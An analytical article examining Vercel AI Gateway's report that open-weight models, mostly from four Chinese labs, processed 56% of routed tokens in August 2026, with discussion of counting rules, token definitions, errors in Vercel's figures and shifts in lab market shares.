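# Open-weight models and the majority of AI tokens: the August 2026 Vercel figures and what they show

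## What was reported, and what do its terms mean?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can be closed-weight or open-weight. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their leading models (GPT, Claude and Gemini) closed-weight, which means they run them on their own computers or those of chosen cloud partners and sell access. Other labs, many of them Chinese, release open-weight models by publishing the trained model as files that anyone can download and run.

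Developers adopted open-weight models early, but it was hard to tell how much they used them for real work. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) describes the older evidence as downloads, experiments and benchmarks, which show that developers are curious about a model but give little evidence of whether companies run their products on it.

*Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) appeared on TechCentral.ie, an Irish technology news site, on 28 September 2026. It reports figures from the software company Vercel's AI Gateway, a service that passes requests from working applications to AI models. In August 2026, open-weight models processed 56% of the tokens (small pieces of text) that went through the gateway and accounted for 14% of the spending. It was the first month in which they processed more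 tokens than closed-weight models.

### The claim and its source

The headline refers to a "majority of AI tokens" without mentioning Vercel, so anyone who saw only the headline would think it described AI use in general. The article's first sentence limits the majority to usage "via Vercel's AI Gateway". The broader claim might still be true, but the article contains no evidence for it, because every figure in it comes from that gateway.

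"For the first time" means the first time since October 2025, a period of only about eleven months. Vercel's published record starts then because the first issue of its monthly report, the *AI Gateway production index*, drew on seven months of traffic ending in April 2026.

TechCentral.ie credits its story to Emerce, a Dutch trade publication, but the figures come from the September issue of Vercel's Production Index, which covers August. Six days earlier, Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, had given the same two percentages on the news site Techstrong.ai and linked to the same issue. Both stories therefore rest on one measurement, which Vercel made of its own traffic. Vaughan-Nichols also kept the qualification that the spending is "estimated", which TechCentral.ie left out. Vercel calculates the spending from list prices, so customers' actual bills may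 differ.

On 19 October, the German technology site heise online reported in *Vercel-Index* (2026) that the share had since passed 70%.

### Tokens and weights

A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. Before a model processes text, a program splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each with a number. The model uses these numbers to calculate how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Longer questions and answers therefore take more computing, which is why companies that run models meter their use in tokens and usually set separate prices for input and output.

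Token prices are low. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) gives the example of GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese lab Z.ai, which is priced at $0.15 per million input tokens. As a rule of thumb, a token is about three-quarters of an English word, so $0.15 pays for the model to read about 750,000 words, or several long novels.

The calculation at each step depends on the model's weights, which are adjustable numbers, often hundreds of billions of them. During training, the lab feeds the model an enormous quantity of text, and after each batch a procedure adjusts the weights slightly to improve the model's guesses at the next token. When training ends the weights stay fixed, and for practical purposes they are the model. Anyone who has the weight files can run the model without going through the lab, or train it further for a special purpose, within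 the terms of the licence.

Anyone can download an open-weight model for free, but the strongest ones need expensive servers full of specialised chips. Many companies would rather pay someone else to run the models, which is why they appear in a table of spending.

### Open weights and open source

People often use "open-weight" and "open source" interchangeably, even when they know the difference. Vercel's first index uses "OSS models" (open-source software) in its summary and "open-weights families" further down, apparently for the same group. Fortune uses "open source" in its headline and "open-weight" in the text.

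Open source is a stricter standard than open weights. In software, it means that the public gets the source code, the human-readable instructions from which a programmer can rebuild and change the program. A model's weights are the end product of training. An outsider who has them can run, test and alter the model, but cannot rebuild it from scratch, because nobody can tell from the weights which texts the lab used, how it filtered them or what it did in which order.

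The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the best-known definition of open source, has a separate definition for AI that requires information about the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a review by the organisation behind the Firefox browser, examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe OSI asks for. Slightly confusingly, the ten points Mozilla prints beside this result are OSI's older criteria for software licences, which do not mention data. Vercel's *Open weight models*, a guide for developers, likewise places these models outside OSI's definition of open source AI because their makers withhold training code and data.

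Labs could choose to publish more. In his introduction to the review, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, points to a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. Few labs go that far. *Open and European language models*, from the Dutch research institute TNO, draws on frameworks with five levels of openness, of which closed source, open-weight and fully open source are the most common. It also discusses "open washing", where a developer advertises the open parts of a model but withholds information that scientists or lawyers would need to assess it.

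A licence to download a model does not always permit every use of it, and Vercel warns in its guide that licence terms can differ between generations of a model family, and even between sizes within one generation.

The 56% figure is for open-weight models, so "open source AI takes the majority" would be a wrong summary of it. The distinction doesn't change the figure, because a gateway handles a request the same way whether or not the lab has published its training data.

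### From an application to a model and back

The company that trains a model (the lab) is not always the company that runs it and answers requests (the provider). The provider of a closed-weight model is usually the lab itself or a large cloud company with a contract. Any company with suitable hardware can provide an open-weight model, so several, including the lab, may offer the same model at different prices and speeds.

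A developer who wants to use models from several labs ordinarily needs an account, a secret key and some custom code for each provider. A gateway replaces these with a single connection. *Vercel AI Gateway*, a documentation page for LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building applications on language models, describes Vercel's version as a proxy service that routes requests to various providers and lets the developer set budgets, monitor usage, spread the load and arrange fallbacks.

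Suppose a customer asks the assistant on an online shop's website about a late parcel. The shop's application combines the question with instructions ("you are a helpful assistant for this shop"), any earlier messages and the name of a model, and sends it all to the gateway. The sample code in Vercel's *AI Gateway is now generally available* uses the name "xai/grok-4", which refers to the lab xAI and its model Grok 4. The gateway checks the shop's key, looks up which providers offer the model and forwards the request to one of them. The provider's computers turn the text into tokens, run the model and send the answer back through the gateway to the shop.

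If the first attempt fails because the provider is down, too slow or over its request limit, the gateway sends the request by another route, and the customer in the shop would probably not notice. Vercel's first index reported that roughly 3.5% of requests were rescued this way.

The model may also need to look something up before it can answer. It then returns an instruction for the shop's software to fetch the parcel's status. The software does so and sends the whole conversation through the gateway again with the result attached. A model that uses outside tools in this way is called an agent. One question can lead to many requests through the gateway, and the tokens in every request count.

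Vercel builds the Production Index by adding up the records of this traffic, with customers' identities removed. If the shop had bought access directly from a lab or run an open-weight model on its own machines, its tokens would not be in the index.

### The labs on the open-weight side

The open-weight share on the gateway is mostly the work of a few companies. For the August issue of the index, Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), Vercel counted four labs as open-weight, all of them Chinese:

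- DeepSeek is the largest of the four on the gateway and sells at very low prices. Its cheapest model, V4 Flash, ran nearly a fifth of all the gateway's tokens in July, more than any other model.
- Moonshot makes the Kimi models. It released Kimi K3, an unusually large model for long agent tasks, on 16 July 2026, and Fortune describes its performance in coding and agent work as close to that of the leading closed models.
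- Z.ai makes the GLM models. GLM 5.2, from June, is for the same kind of long task as Kimi K3; the cheaper GLM-5.3-Flash circulated among developers in August under the name Ox Alpha before Z.ai confirmed that it was the maker.
- MiniMax has a smaller place in Vercel's reports, though in April its models ran a tenth of the gateway's tokens for building software.

### Vercel and its interest in the result

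Vercel mainly hosts websites and web applications for other firms. It also maintains Next.js, a popular free framework for building them. The AI Gateway is an addition to that business. Sacra's *AI Gateway Market Splits Into Three* compares the gateway with OpenRouter, a rival that charges a fee of roughly 5% on what customers spend on tokens. Sacra attributes the gateway's appeal to convenience, because a team that already builds on Vercel's platform gets one key and one bill.

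Vercel does not seem to earn much from tokens. Briefly's *Vercel Introduces AI Gateway for Multi-Model Integration* reports that customers can use their own keys from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and pay no markup. The sample request in Vercel's launch announcement is a question to the model about how the gateway can have no markup on tokens. Vercel probably gains more from developers who depend on the gateway and stay for its other products.

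That gives Vercel a stake in customers using many models. A team that uses a dozen models, and switches whenever a cheaper one comes out, has good reason to want a gateway. If a team is content with one lab, it can buy from that lab directly and needs a gateway only in case of breakdowns. Vercel's first index ends by advising readers to plan for several models across providers, assume that fallbacks will be necessary, and design routing into the application from the start. Vercel makes a similar pitch in the August issue, which describes switching models as "a one-line change". Vaughan-Nichols reports that when Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, celebrated a record day for open-weight models in August, he added that developers' tools still need adapting to work with any model.

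Vercel's guide to open-weight models has the same slant, though less obviously. In it, Vercel says that running such a model on one's own machines pays off only above 50 million tokens a day, so most teams are really choosing between two kinds of managed service. That may well be right, but a company that loses traffic when customers self-host would also want them to believe it.

Vercel's commercial interest is not a good reason to think the 56% is unreliable. Counting tokens is routine for a gateway, and Vercel published the much less flattering 14% alongside it. The company also doesn't obviously gain from open-weight models as such, since it would be no better off if everyone settled on one of them than if everyone settled on Claude. Its interest is more likely to affect which comparisons it publishes and how it words them. A bigger worry is that its customers may not be typical. They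 signed up for a service whose selling point is easy switching, so they are likely to move to a cheap new model sooner than a company with a yearly contract at a single lab.

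## What does a share of tokens count?

Even if Vercel's customers were typical of everyone who uses AI, the 56% would still depend on which models Vercel classes as open-weight and how many tokens each model uses. A simple question can use a few hundred tokens, and a long task can use more than a million.

### Which models count as open-weight

Vercel calculated the open-weight shares of volume and spending by provider, according to the notes to *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), the July issue of its Production Index. This is a shortcut that avoids marking every model on the gateway as open or closed. A request counts as open-weight if one of the four Chinese labs answered it with one of its own models. Vercel kept this rule in the August issue.

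This rule leaves out open-weight models from every other lab, including Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. It also leaves out the four labs' own models when another company runs them. If an American hosting company answers a request with Kimi K3, perhaps because the customer doesn't want to send data to China, the tokens count toward the gateway's total but not the open-weight share. The same would presumably happen if DeepSeek's service failed and the gateway sent the request to another company's copy of the model.

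Vercel calls the rule conservative, which seems right. The rule could overstate the open-weight share only if one of the four labs also sold models whose weights it had not published. Vercel used the fuller method for a different figure in the same issue, counting Qwen, Gemma, GPT-OSS and Kimi whichever company provided them. It found that roughly one in eight enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in June.

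The July data put a limit on how much the rule can have missed. According to Vercel, Anthropic had 29.8% of that month's tokens, OpenAI 12.8% and Google 10.7%, while the four open-weight labs had 36%. That leaves just under 11% for xAI and everyone else. Even if every one of those remaining tokens came from an open-weight model, the open-weight share in July would have been about 47%. So August was very likely the first month with an open-weight majority on a wide definition as well as on the narrow one. (This assumes that Vercel did not file much GPT-OSS or Gemma traffic under OpenAI and Google.)

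### Did Vercel change the rule in September?

It is less clear which rule produced the 56%. Neither Kitson nor Vaughan-Nichols mentions one, and their figures for earlier months give conflicting evidence. Vaughan-Nichols gives 36% for July, which matches the August issue, but Kitson gives 13% for April, when Vercel had twice published 11%.

A wider definition would explain the 13%. In the first index, Vercel gave Google 38% of April's tokens, Anthropic 26%, OpenAI 13% and xAI 10%, which left about 13% for all the smaller labs together. The four open-weight labs had 11%, and adding other small labs with open-weight models could bring the total to roughly 13%. But a wider definition should have raised July's share too, and Vaughan-Nichols gives 36%, so July's share does not seem to have risen, unless he took the number from the older issue.

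Vercel may instead have corrected its April data and kept the rule. In the July issue, Vercel warned that it might revise earlier months "as data completes". In August it changed the reason to "as methodology is updated". The new wording appeared one issue before the April number changed, but this is only weak evidence that the rule changed, since a company could reword a standard note for many reasons. On balance, the rule probably stayed the same.

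Which definition Vercel used in August matters mostly for the size of that month's jump. If Vercel kept the four-lab definition, the full open-weight share was somewhat higher than 56%. If it adopted a wider one, 56% is close to the full share, but some of the rise from July's 36% came from the new definition. Even then, at least nine of the twenty points came from a change in what customers used, because the widest possible definition gives about 47% for July.

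### The daily leaderboard

Vercel also publishes daily figures that anyone can download. *AI Gateway Leaderboards*, a page in Vercel's documentation, describes public charts of each model's and each lab's share of tokens, requests and spending since 1 October 2025. The documentation describes no category for open-weight models, so anyone using the charts to calculate an open-weight share has to decide which models or labs to count. "Lab" means the creator of a model, so a total by lab would count Kimi K3 under Moonshot regardless of who ran it. This differs slightly from the rule in the index.

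Vaughan-Nichols reports that open-weight models had 62% of the tokens on 22 August, the record day that Vercel's chief executive celebrated. That is compatible with a monthly figure of 56%. Constellation Research, also citing Vercel's data, reports a share of 28.4% on 24 June and about half of all token volume over the latest two months.

"About half" is a little higher than the index figures suggest. The monthly shares of 29%, 36% and 56% give a plain average of about 43% over the sixty days from 24 June to 22 August. If August was busier than July, its days should count for more, but even if daily traffic doubled, the average would be only about 47%. Constellation Research may have rounded up, or the count may include more open-weight models than the index does. Either way, the figure doesn't independently support the August majority, because both numbers come from the same traffic.

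The public charts show percentages but not absolute volumes, so they are easy to misread: a lab can lose share even as its customers use it more. The gateway's total volume grew 59% in July, according to Vercel, as the open-weight share rose from 29% to 36%. Open-weight tokens therefore roughly doubled, and all other tokens grew by about 43%. In August the closed-weight share fell much more steeply, from 64% to 44%, so closed-weight tokens would have increased only if the gateway's total volume rose by more than 45%.

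### What goes into the total

In the August issue, Vercel defines volume as "all tokens routed through AI Gateway". It counts images and videos separately, by the number generated. It does not break the tokens down further, although they come in several kinds:

- Input tokens are everything the model reads: the application's instructions, the user's question, earlier messages and any documents that come with them.
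- Output tokens are what the model writes.
- Reasoning tokens are output that many models produce before the answer, as they work through a problem. The user may never see them, but the model writes them one at a time like any other output, and providers usually charge for them.
- Cached tokens are input that the provider has processed recently. If a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one, the provider can reuse the stored results of its earlier calculation, usually at a lower price.

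The gateway's dashboard shows customers their input and output token counts, according to Host Hunters' *Observability added to AI Gateway alpha*, a repost of a Vercel announcement. The total in the index is probably the sum of the two. The data company Databricks defines total tokens that way for its own gateway in *Usage tracking*, where a request with 100 input and 100 output tokens has a total of 200. Under that definition, reasoning tokens count as output and cached tokens normally count as input. The phrase "all tokens" fits this reading, though Vercel's notes don't mention reasoning or cached tokens.

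Such a total counts every token equally, whatever the model does with it. Vercel's *AI model leaderboards*, the page with the live charts, lists text-embedding-3-small, which 8.5% of the gateway's teams used between mid-August and mid-November. It is an embedding model, which outputs only a list of numbers for each passage of text so that software can search for passages with similar meanings. If Vercel includes such models in the total, a company that feeds one a million tokens of old documents adds as much to the gateway's volume as a company whose model writes a million tokens of code.

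Tokens also differ in length from one model to the next, because each lab can build its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. A common method starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text, until the vocabulary (the set of possible tokens) reaches a chosen size. If the sample contains a lot of Chinese, common Chinese words become single tokens, while another lab's tokenizer might split them into several. A larger vocabulary can include more whole words and phrases, so it generally produces fewer tokens for the same text.

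The same long email might therefore be 900 tokens for one model and 1,100 for another. Vercel's notes describe no conversion to a common unit. If customers moved all such emails from the first model to the second, the recorded volume would rise by 22% even if the number of emails stayed the same. The effect on the open-weight share depends on the languages and kinds of text that go through the gateway, which Vercel does not report.

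### Why agents use so many tokens

Token use varies mostly with the type of task. A language model keeps no memory of a conversation between requests, so it has to process the whole conversation again after every tool call an agent makes.

Suppose an agent's first request contains 2,000 tokens, and each step adds 1,000 more for the model's instruction to a tool and the tool's reply. The second request then contains 3,000 tokens and the tenth contains 11,000. Together, the ten requests contain 65,000 input tokens but only 11,000 tokens of material, because each request resends what came before. If the first request has *a* tokens and each step adds *b*, then *n* requests contain *na* + *bn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens. The second term grows with roughly the square of the number of requests, so long tasks quickly come to account for most of the tokens. Twenty requests would contain 230,000 tokens and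 fifty would contain 1.3 million. Constellation Research uses 20 or 50 calls as its example of an agent completing one business process.

In the first index, Vercel estimates that an agent making ten tool calls uses roughly ten times the tokens of a chat. That would be right if every request were the same length. In the example here, the ten requests contain more than thirty times as many tokens as the first request. Real agents often shorten or summarise their history to keep requests from growing too long, so actual ratios vary a lot.

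Whether Vercel counts cached tokens also matters. In the example, 54,000 of the 65,000 input tokens are repeats that a provider could take from its cache. If Vercel left those out, the job would add 11,000 input tokens to the index, about a sixth as many. The open-weight share could then be higher or lower than 56%, depending on whether customers of open-weight or closed models run more long tasks.

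### An error in the tool-call figures

According to Vercel, 22.2% of its gateway's requests in April 2026 ended in a tool call, and those requests carried 58.9% of the tokens. Their average size was therefore 2.65 times the average for all requests (58.9 divided by 22.2), while the other requests averaged about 0.53 times (41.1 divided by 77.8). This makes the average tool-call request about five times as large as the average of the rest. Vercel's statement that tool-using requests are "about 2.6× more token-heavy than the rest" is wrong because the 2.6 compares them with all requests, themselves included.

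The error also hides a trend. In October 2025, 11.4% of requests ended in a tool call and carried 31.6% of the tokens. Vercel's method gives a ratio of 2.8 for that month, which makes the gap appear to have narrowed slightly by April. Compared with requests that didn't end in a tool call, tool-call requests went from 3.6 times as large to five times as large. The growth may have paused after that. Host Hunters' *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend*, a repost of Vercel's June issue, puts tool calls at just under a quarter of requests and well over half of tokens in May, both roughly unchanged from April.

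Even the corrected numbers probably understate how many tokens agents use, because Vercel puts a request in the tool-call group only if it *ends* in a tool call. After the online shop's assistant has fetched the status of a late parcel, the model reads the whole conversation and writes a reply to the customer. That last request is the longest in the sequence, but Vercel leaves it out of the tool-call group because it ends in ordinary text.

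The first index contains at least one other mistake. Vercel divides April's traffic into eight uses, such as coding agents and personal assistants. Their token shares add up to about 120% and their spending shares to about 80%. Overlapping categories could explain the first total but probably not both, so Vercel may have swapped some of the token and spending figures. These mistakes cast little doubt on the 56%, which requires only sorting and addition, but they make it more plausible that the 13% for April was also a misprint.

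### Heavy requests and heavy users

A lab's token share can rise without a matching rise in the number of requests. Moonshot's Kimi K3 arrived on the gateway in July and used about twelve times as many tokens per request as its predecessor, K2.5. By the end of the month, its requests were as large as those of Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's expensive models. Vercel attributes this to the long agent tasks Moonshot designed K3 for. It also reports that the older Kimi models lost little traffic, so customers mostly brought new work to K3.

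Kimi's total volume more than quadrupled that month. If requests to the older Kimi models were about as long as K2.5's, that growth would have required only about a quarter more requests. Longer requests can also greatly increase a model's share of tokens. A model that receives 1% of a platform's requests, all of average length, has 1% of its tokens. If those requests become twelve times as long and nothing else changes, its share rises to nearly 11%.

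A model's number of customers can also grow far faster than its token use. According to Vercel, this happened with GLM 5.2 in the two weeks after Z.ai released it in June. Presumably many teams were trying it out on small jobs.

The ranking by number of teams is very different from the token totals. Between mid-August and mid-November, none of the ten models used by the most teams came from the four open-weight labs. Jev, a specialised model that returns structured decisions for other software, was first with 19.0% of teams, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was tenth with 7.0%. So no model from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai or MiniMax can have been used by more than about 7% of teams. Vercel also lists the nine models that are most often a team's main model by tokens. None comes from the four labs, and the ninth is the main model for only 2.5% of teams.

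Some teams may have used several open-weight models, and a ranking of individual models splits a lab's customers among its products. Even so, these lists are hard to reconcile with a token majority unless a fairly small number of heavy users supplied most of the open-weight volume. The 56% is a share of the gateway's traffic, and most teams on the gateway may have sent little or none of their work to an open-weight model.

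### From tokens to work

Processing most of the tokens means that open-weight models did most of the work only if they use about as many tokens as closed-weight models for the same job.

Let *r* be the number of tokens an open-weight model uses for a job, divided by the number a closed-weight model would use. If open-weight models have a share *s* of the tokens, their share of the work is (*s*/*r*) / (*s*/*r* + 1 − *s*). With 56% of the tokens, they would have done half the work if *r* were 56/44, or about 1.27. If they needed twice as many tokens per job, they would have done about 39% of the work. At the share of over 70% that heise online reported in mid-October, they would have to use about 2.3 times as many tokens per job before their share of the work fell to half.

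| Tokens an open-weight model uses for the same job | Share of work at 56% of tokens | Share of work at 70% of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 56% | 70% |
| 1.27 times as many | 50% | 65% |
| 1.5 times as many | 46% | 61% |
| Twice as many | 39% | 54% |
| Four times as many | 24% | 37% |

Nous Research, which develops open-weight models, tested this in *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* (2025). It gave a range of models short factual questions, mathematics problems and logic puzzles, and counted the tokens each model produced, including reasoning. The open-weight models generally used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as the closed ones. On simple factual questions, some used up to ten times as many because they reasoned at length about questions they could have answered immediately. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS was an exception and used few tokens, but Vercel's four-lab rule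 leaves it out.

Even at the bottom of that range, 56% of the tokens would represent less than half of the work. But the range may not apply to the gateway, because the test dates from August 2025 and the models that led the gateway a year later were newer. Nous Research also counted only output, whereas much of the gateway's volume is probably input that agents read repeatedly.

Suppose a tenth of the tokens a closed-weight model uses on a job are output. An open-weight model that reads the same material but writes twice as much would use 1.1 times as many tokens in total. Open-weight models with 56% of the tokens would then have done about 54% of the work. If they wrote four times as much, they would use 1.3 times as many tokens, and their share of the work would be just under half. So longer reasoning alone might not overturn the majority, at least in agent work.

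The number of steps could make a bigger difference. If a weaker model takes fifteen requests to finish a job that a stronger one finishes in ten, the agent in the earlier example reads 135,000 tokens instead of 65,000, about twice as many. That would reduce the open-weight share of the work to about 38%. Failed attempts have the same effect, because the index includes the tokens of both runs when a customer runs a job twice to get a usable answer. The effect could also be reversed if the closed-weight model takes extra steps to check its work.

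Vercel's reports do not settle the matter, because they give no figures for tokens per completed task. The closest evidence is that Kimi K3's requests were as large as Opus 4.8's, but that does not show how many requests each model needed or whether customers gave them similar jobs. If customers mostly keep their hardest problems for closed-weight models, few jobs on the gateway may allow a direct comparison.

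## How did the open-weight share pass half, and did it last?

The open-weight share of the gateway's tokens was below 10% in December 2025, according to Vaughan-Nichols, and still only about 11% in April 2026. By August it had risen to 56%.

| Month | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight tokens per 100 other tokens | Main source of new open-weight tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | under 10% | under 11 | |
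| April 2026 | 11% (later given as 13%) | 12 | Kimi, MiniMax and GLM models |
| May | about 25% (estimate) | 33 | DeepSeek V4 |
| June | 29% | 41 | DeepSeek V4 |
| July | 36% | 56 | DeepSeek V4 Flash, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 |
| August | 56% | 127 | probably cheap models |
| September | over 70% | over 233 | |

The May figure is an estimate from the shares of individual labs. Vercel's June issue, which covers May, put DeepSeek at 17%. The other three open-weight labs together had about 10% in April and about 6% in June, so the total for May was probably between 23% and 27%.

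The third column shows the pace better than the percentages do, because it compares open-weight growth with the growth of everything else. It nearly tripled in May and more than doubled in August, but changed much less in June and July. So the open-weight share passed half mainly because of two jumps, which seem to have had different causes.

### DeepSeek's arrival in May

DeepSeek had less than 1% of the gateway's tokens in April. The open-weight models customers used then were mostly Kimi, MiniMax and GLM. Vercel noted in its first index that customers showed no loyalty to any of the labs that made them.

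In May, customers started sending large amounts of work to DeepSeek's new V4 models. DeepSeek's share rose to 17% that month, 22.6% in June and about a quarter in July. The gateway's total volume doubled between May and July, so DeepSeek's tokens roughly tripled, after already jumping in May.

V4 Flash alone processed about half of all open-weight tokens in July, and nearly a fifth of all tokens. It processed 70% more tokens than the next most used model, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index — August 2026* (2026), which covers July.

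The other open-weight labs did not benefit from the growth at first. Their combined share fell between April and June roughly in proportion to the gateway's growth, so they received about the same number of tokens in both months.

### GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3

Z.ai made GLM 5.2 available to developers on 16 June. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index — July 2026* (2026) reports that the model's daily volume grew about fiftyfold by the end of the month. It accounted for 76% of the GLM family's June tokens, despite being available for barely two weeks of the month. It ranked eleventh on the gateway in the final week and reached seventh on its best days.

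Nearly any successful model can grow fiftyfold if the count starts on the day of release. GLM 5.2 had little effect on June's open-weight share, since Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax together still had only about 6% of tokens. DeepSeek's gain of more than five points was enough to explain all of the month's rise.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a closed-weight model, on 9 June, and within four days customers were sending it 22 requests for every 100 they sent to Opus 4.8. On 12 June a US export-control directive took effect, and Anthropic had to suspend the model until 1 July. There is little sign that the suspension pushed customers towards open-weight models, as Anthropic had 32% of the gateway's tokens in June, more than in April or July.

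The other open-weight labs began to account for a significant share of tokens in July. The daily volume of Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, tripled between its first week and the last week of the month, and on the last full day of July it was the eighth most used model. Together, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax went from about 6% of tokens to about 11% in a month when the total grew by 59%, so their combined volume nearly tripled.

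In July, DeepSeek still added more tokens than the other three labs combined and accounted for about three-fifths of the open-weight increase. But it grew only a little faster than the gateway as a whole, so its share rose by two or three points. Most of the seven-point rise in the open-weight share came from the smaller labs.

### How Google lost its lead

In April, Google had the largest share of the gateway's tokens of any lab. By July, it was fourth in Vercel's ranking, with less than a third of its April share.

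| Lab | April | June | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 38% | 24% | 11% |
| Anthropic | 26% | 32% | 30% |
| OpenAI | 13% | 10% | 13% |
| DeepSeek | under 1% | 23% | about 25% |
| Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax | about 10% | about 6% | about 11% |
| xAI and all others | about 12% | about 5% | about 11% |

Google's April lead was recent and depended heavily on Gemini Flash, its cheap, fast model. Customers mostly used Flash for consumer products that need each answer to cost very little. In its first index, Vercel called the lead a bet on a single product and said it would rise and fall with Flash. Google's lead fell almost immediately afterward.

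Until June, Google lost share without losing much actual use, because nearly all the new work went to other providers. The later issues do not give total volume growth for May, but they show that the average price per token rose almost 20% that month and that spending grew more than twice as fast as volume. If volume grows by *g* and the price by 20%, spending grows by 0.2 + 1.2*g*, which is more than 2*g* only if *g* is below 25%. Combined with June's growth of 29%, this means total volume rose by at most about 61% from April to June. Google's share fell from 38% to 24% over the same period, so its tokens rose by 2% at most and may have fallen slightly.

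In July, by contrast, Google's share fell from 24.0% to 10.7% while total token volume grew 59%, so Google's volume dropped by about 29%. In June, Google had 57% of the tokens for personal assistants and 54% of those for education, but less than 2% of those for coding agents. In July, its share of personal-assistant tokens fell by more than half, and DeepSeek's more than tripled.

Vercel adds that most of the share Google lost went to DeepSeek. That fits the period since April, over which Google lost about 27 points and DeepSeek gained about 24, but not the gateway-wide figures for July alone, when Google lost 13 points and DeepSeek gained two or three. The other open-weight labs gained about five points that month, OpenAI gained two and a half, and xAI and unnamed labs together gained about six. Vercel may have meant only personal assistants. Or Google's customers may have moved to DeepSeek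 while some of DeepSeek's earlier users moved to Kimi K3 or GLM 5.2, which net shares wouldn't show.

xAI seems to have lost ground even earlier. It had 10% of tokens in April, and by June it shared about 5% with all the unnamed labs. Its Grok models had been a cheap choice for building software, with 20% of the tokens in that category, and Vercel had warned that any lab that matched xAI's price could take the work. By July, DeepSeek was running nearly a third of coding tokens. Between April and July, then, open-weight models mostly replaced other cheap models. Anthropic, the most expensive of the large labs, kept a share close to 30%.

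### What caused the August jump?

The closed-weight share fell by twenty points in August, from 64% to 44%. Google's decline cannot explain the whole drop, because Google held only 10.7% beforehand.

Anthropic's share of tokens probably fell too. It took 64% of spending in August, according to Kitson, almost the same as in July, but the average price of a token on the gateway had fallen by 23.2%. If Anthropic's own average price had not changed, 64% of spending would have bought about 22% or 23% of the tokens. Its average price probably did fall a little, because many customers moved from Fable 5 to Opus 5, which costs about half as much per token. That would put its token share in the low or middle twenties, down from 30%. The combined share of Google, OpenAI, xAI and the rest would then have dropped from about 34% to about 20%.

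Prices suggest that Kimi K3 did not cause the open-weight gain in August, even though that was its first full month. K3 and GLM 5.2 are expensive for open-weight models, at more than eleven times DeepSeek's price per token. When customers started using them in July, the average price of an open-weight token rose by about half. In August it fell by about a fifth. Open-weight models' share of spending rose from 8.6% to 14% between July and August, while their share of tokens rose from 36% to 56% and the average price per token across all models fell.

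Most of the added open-weight tokens in August probably came from cheap models. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which costs about a sixteenth of the gateway's average price, was already the most used model, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash, also low-priced, started circulating that month. A cut in the labs' list prices could also have lowered the average price, but would not by itself have added tokens. If Vercel widened its definition of open-weight in September, some of the jump, though no more than about half, came from the change in counting.

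### Did customers use closed-weight models less?

In July, closed-weight tokens grew by about 43% even though their share fell. In May, they grew by at most 8% and may have declined.

For August, the answer depends on whether the gateway's total volume grew by more than about 45%, and neither Kitson nor Vaughan-Nichols reports that growth. The average price fell 23.2%, so any given rate of growth in volume implies a specific rate of growth in spending.

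| Growth in total tokens, August | Growth in total spending | Open-weight tokens | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −23% | +56% | −31% |
| 29%, as in June | −1% | +101% | −11% |
| 45% | +12% | +126% | no change |
| 59%, as in July | +22% | +147% | +9% |

Closed-weight use therefore shrank only if customers' total spending grew by less than about 12%. That would have been a sharp slowdown from 27% in June and 37% in July, but it is plausible. Fable 5's share of the gateway's spending fell from 13.2% in July to 4.9% in August, and nine in ten of the teams that used it cut back. A team that moves the same work to a model at half the price spends less without using fewer tokens.

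If total spending grew by between zero and July's 37%, closed-weight volume was between 10% lower and 23% higher. Open-weight volume at least doubled across that range. The August majority came mainly from this growth in open-weight tokens, and it is unclear whether customers also moved much work away from closed-weight models.

### The share after August

The open-weight majority continued the following month. Heise online reported that the share was over 70% and that customers were increasingly willing to switch models. Both findings come from the October issue of the index, which would cover September on Vercel's usual schedule. It might also include some days in October, since the September issue included figures from the first half of September.

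Part of the September increase happened before the end of August. The daily share reached 62% on 22 August, compared with 56% for the month as a whole. Vercel's chief executive wrote that day that the record was very likely "just the start", because companies were still early in adopting open-weight models. His prediction held in September on Vercel's own gateway.

An open-weight share of 70% makes it harder to believe that closed-weight use kept growing. Customers sent fewer tokens to closed-weight models in September than in July unless the gateway's total more than doubled over those two months. It had done so once before, from May to July.

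### Models with a half-life of six weeks

The November figures are about how long customers stay with a model. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models* on the technology site TechRadar, reported from Vercel's data that AI models now have a half-life of six weeks. Most traffic runs on models less than two months old.

A half-life is the time in which a quantity falls by half. Here it most naturally means that in six weeks, the models in use today will carry half of the gateway's traffic and newer models will carry the rest. If the share of today's models keeps halving every six weeks, the fraction left after *t* weeks is 2^(−*t*/6). After two months, they would carry about 37% of the traffic and newer models about 63%, which agrees with the other part of Cawley's report.

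Turnover was already fast in the summer. In July, 81% of tokens ran on models that had not been on the gateway six months earlier, which corresponds to a half-life of about eleven weeks. Thousands of teams used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, and Vercel found that three in five of them had changed at least a quarter of their model mix. If the half-life figure measures the same thing, customers were replacing models almost twice as fast by the autumn.

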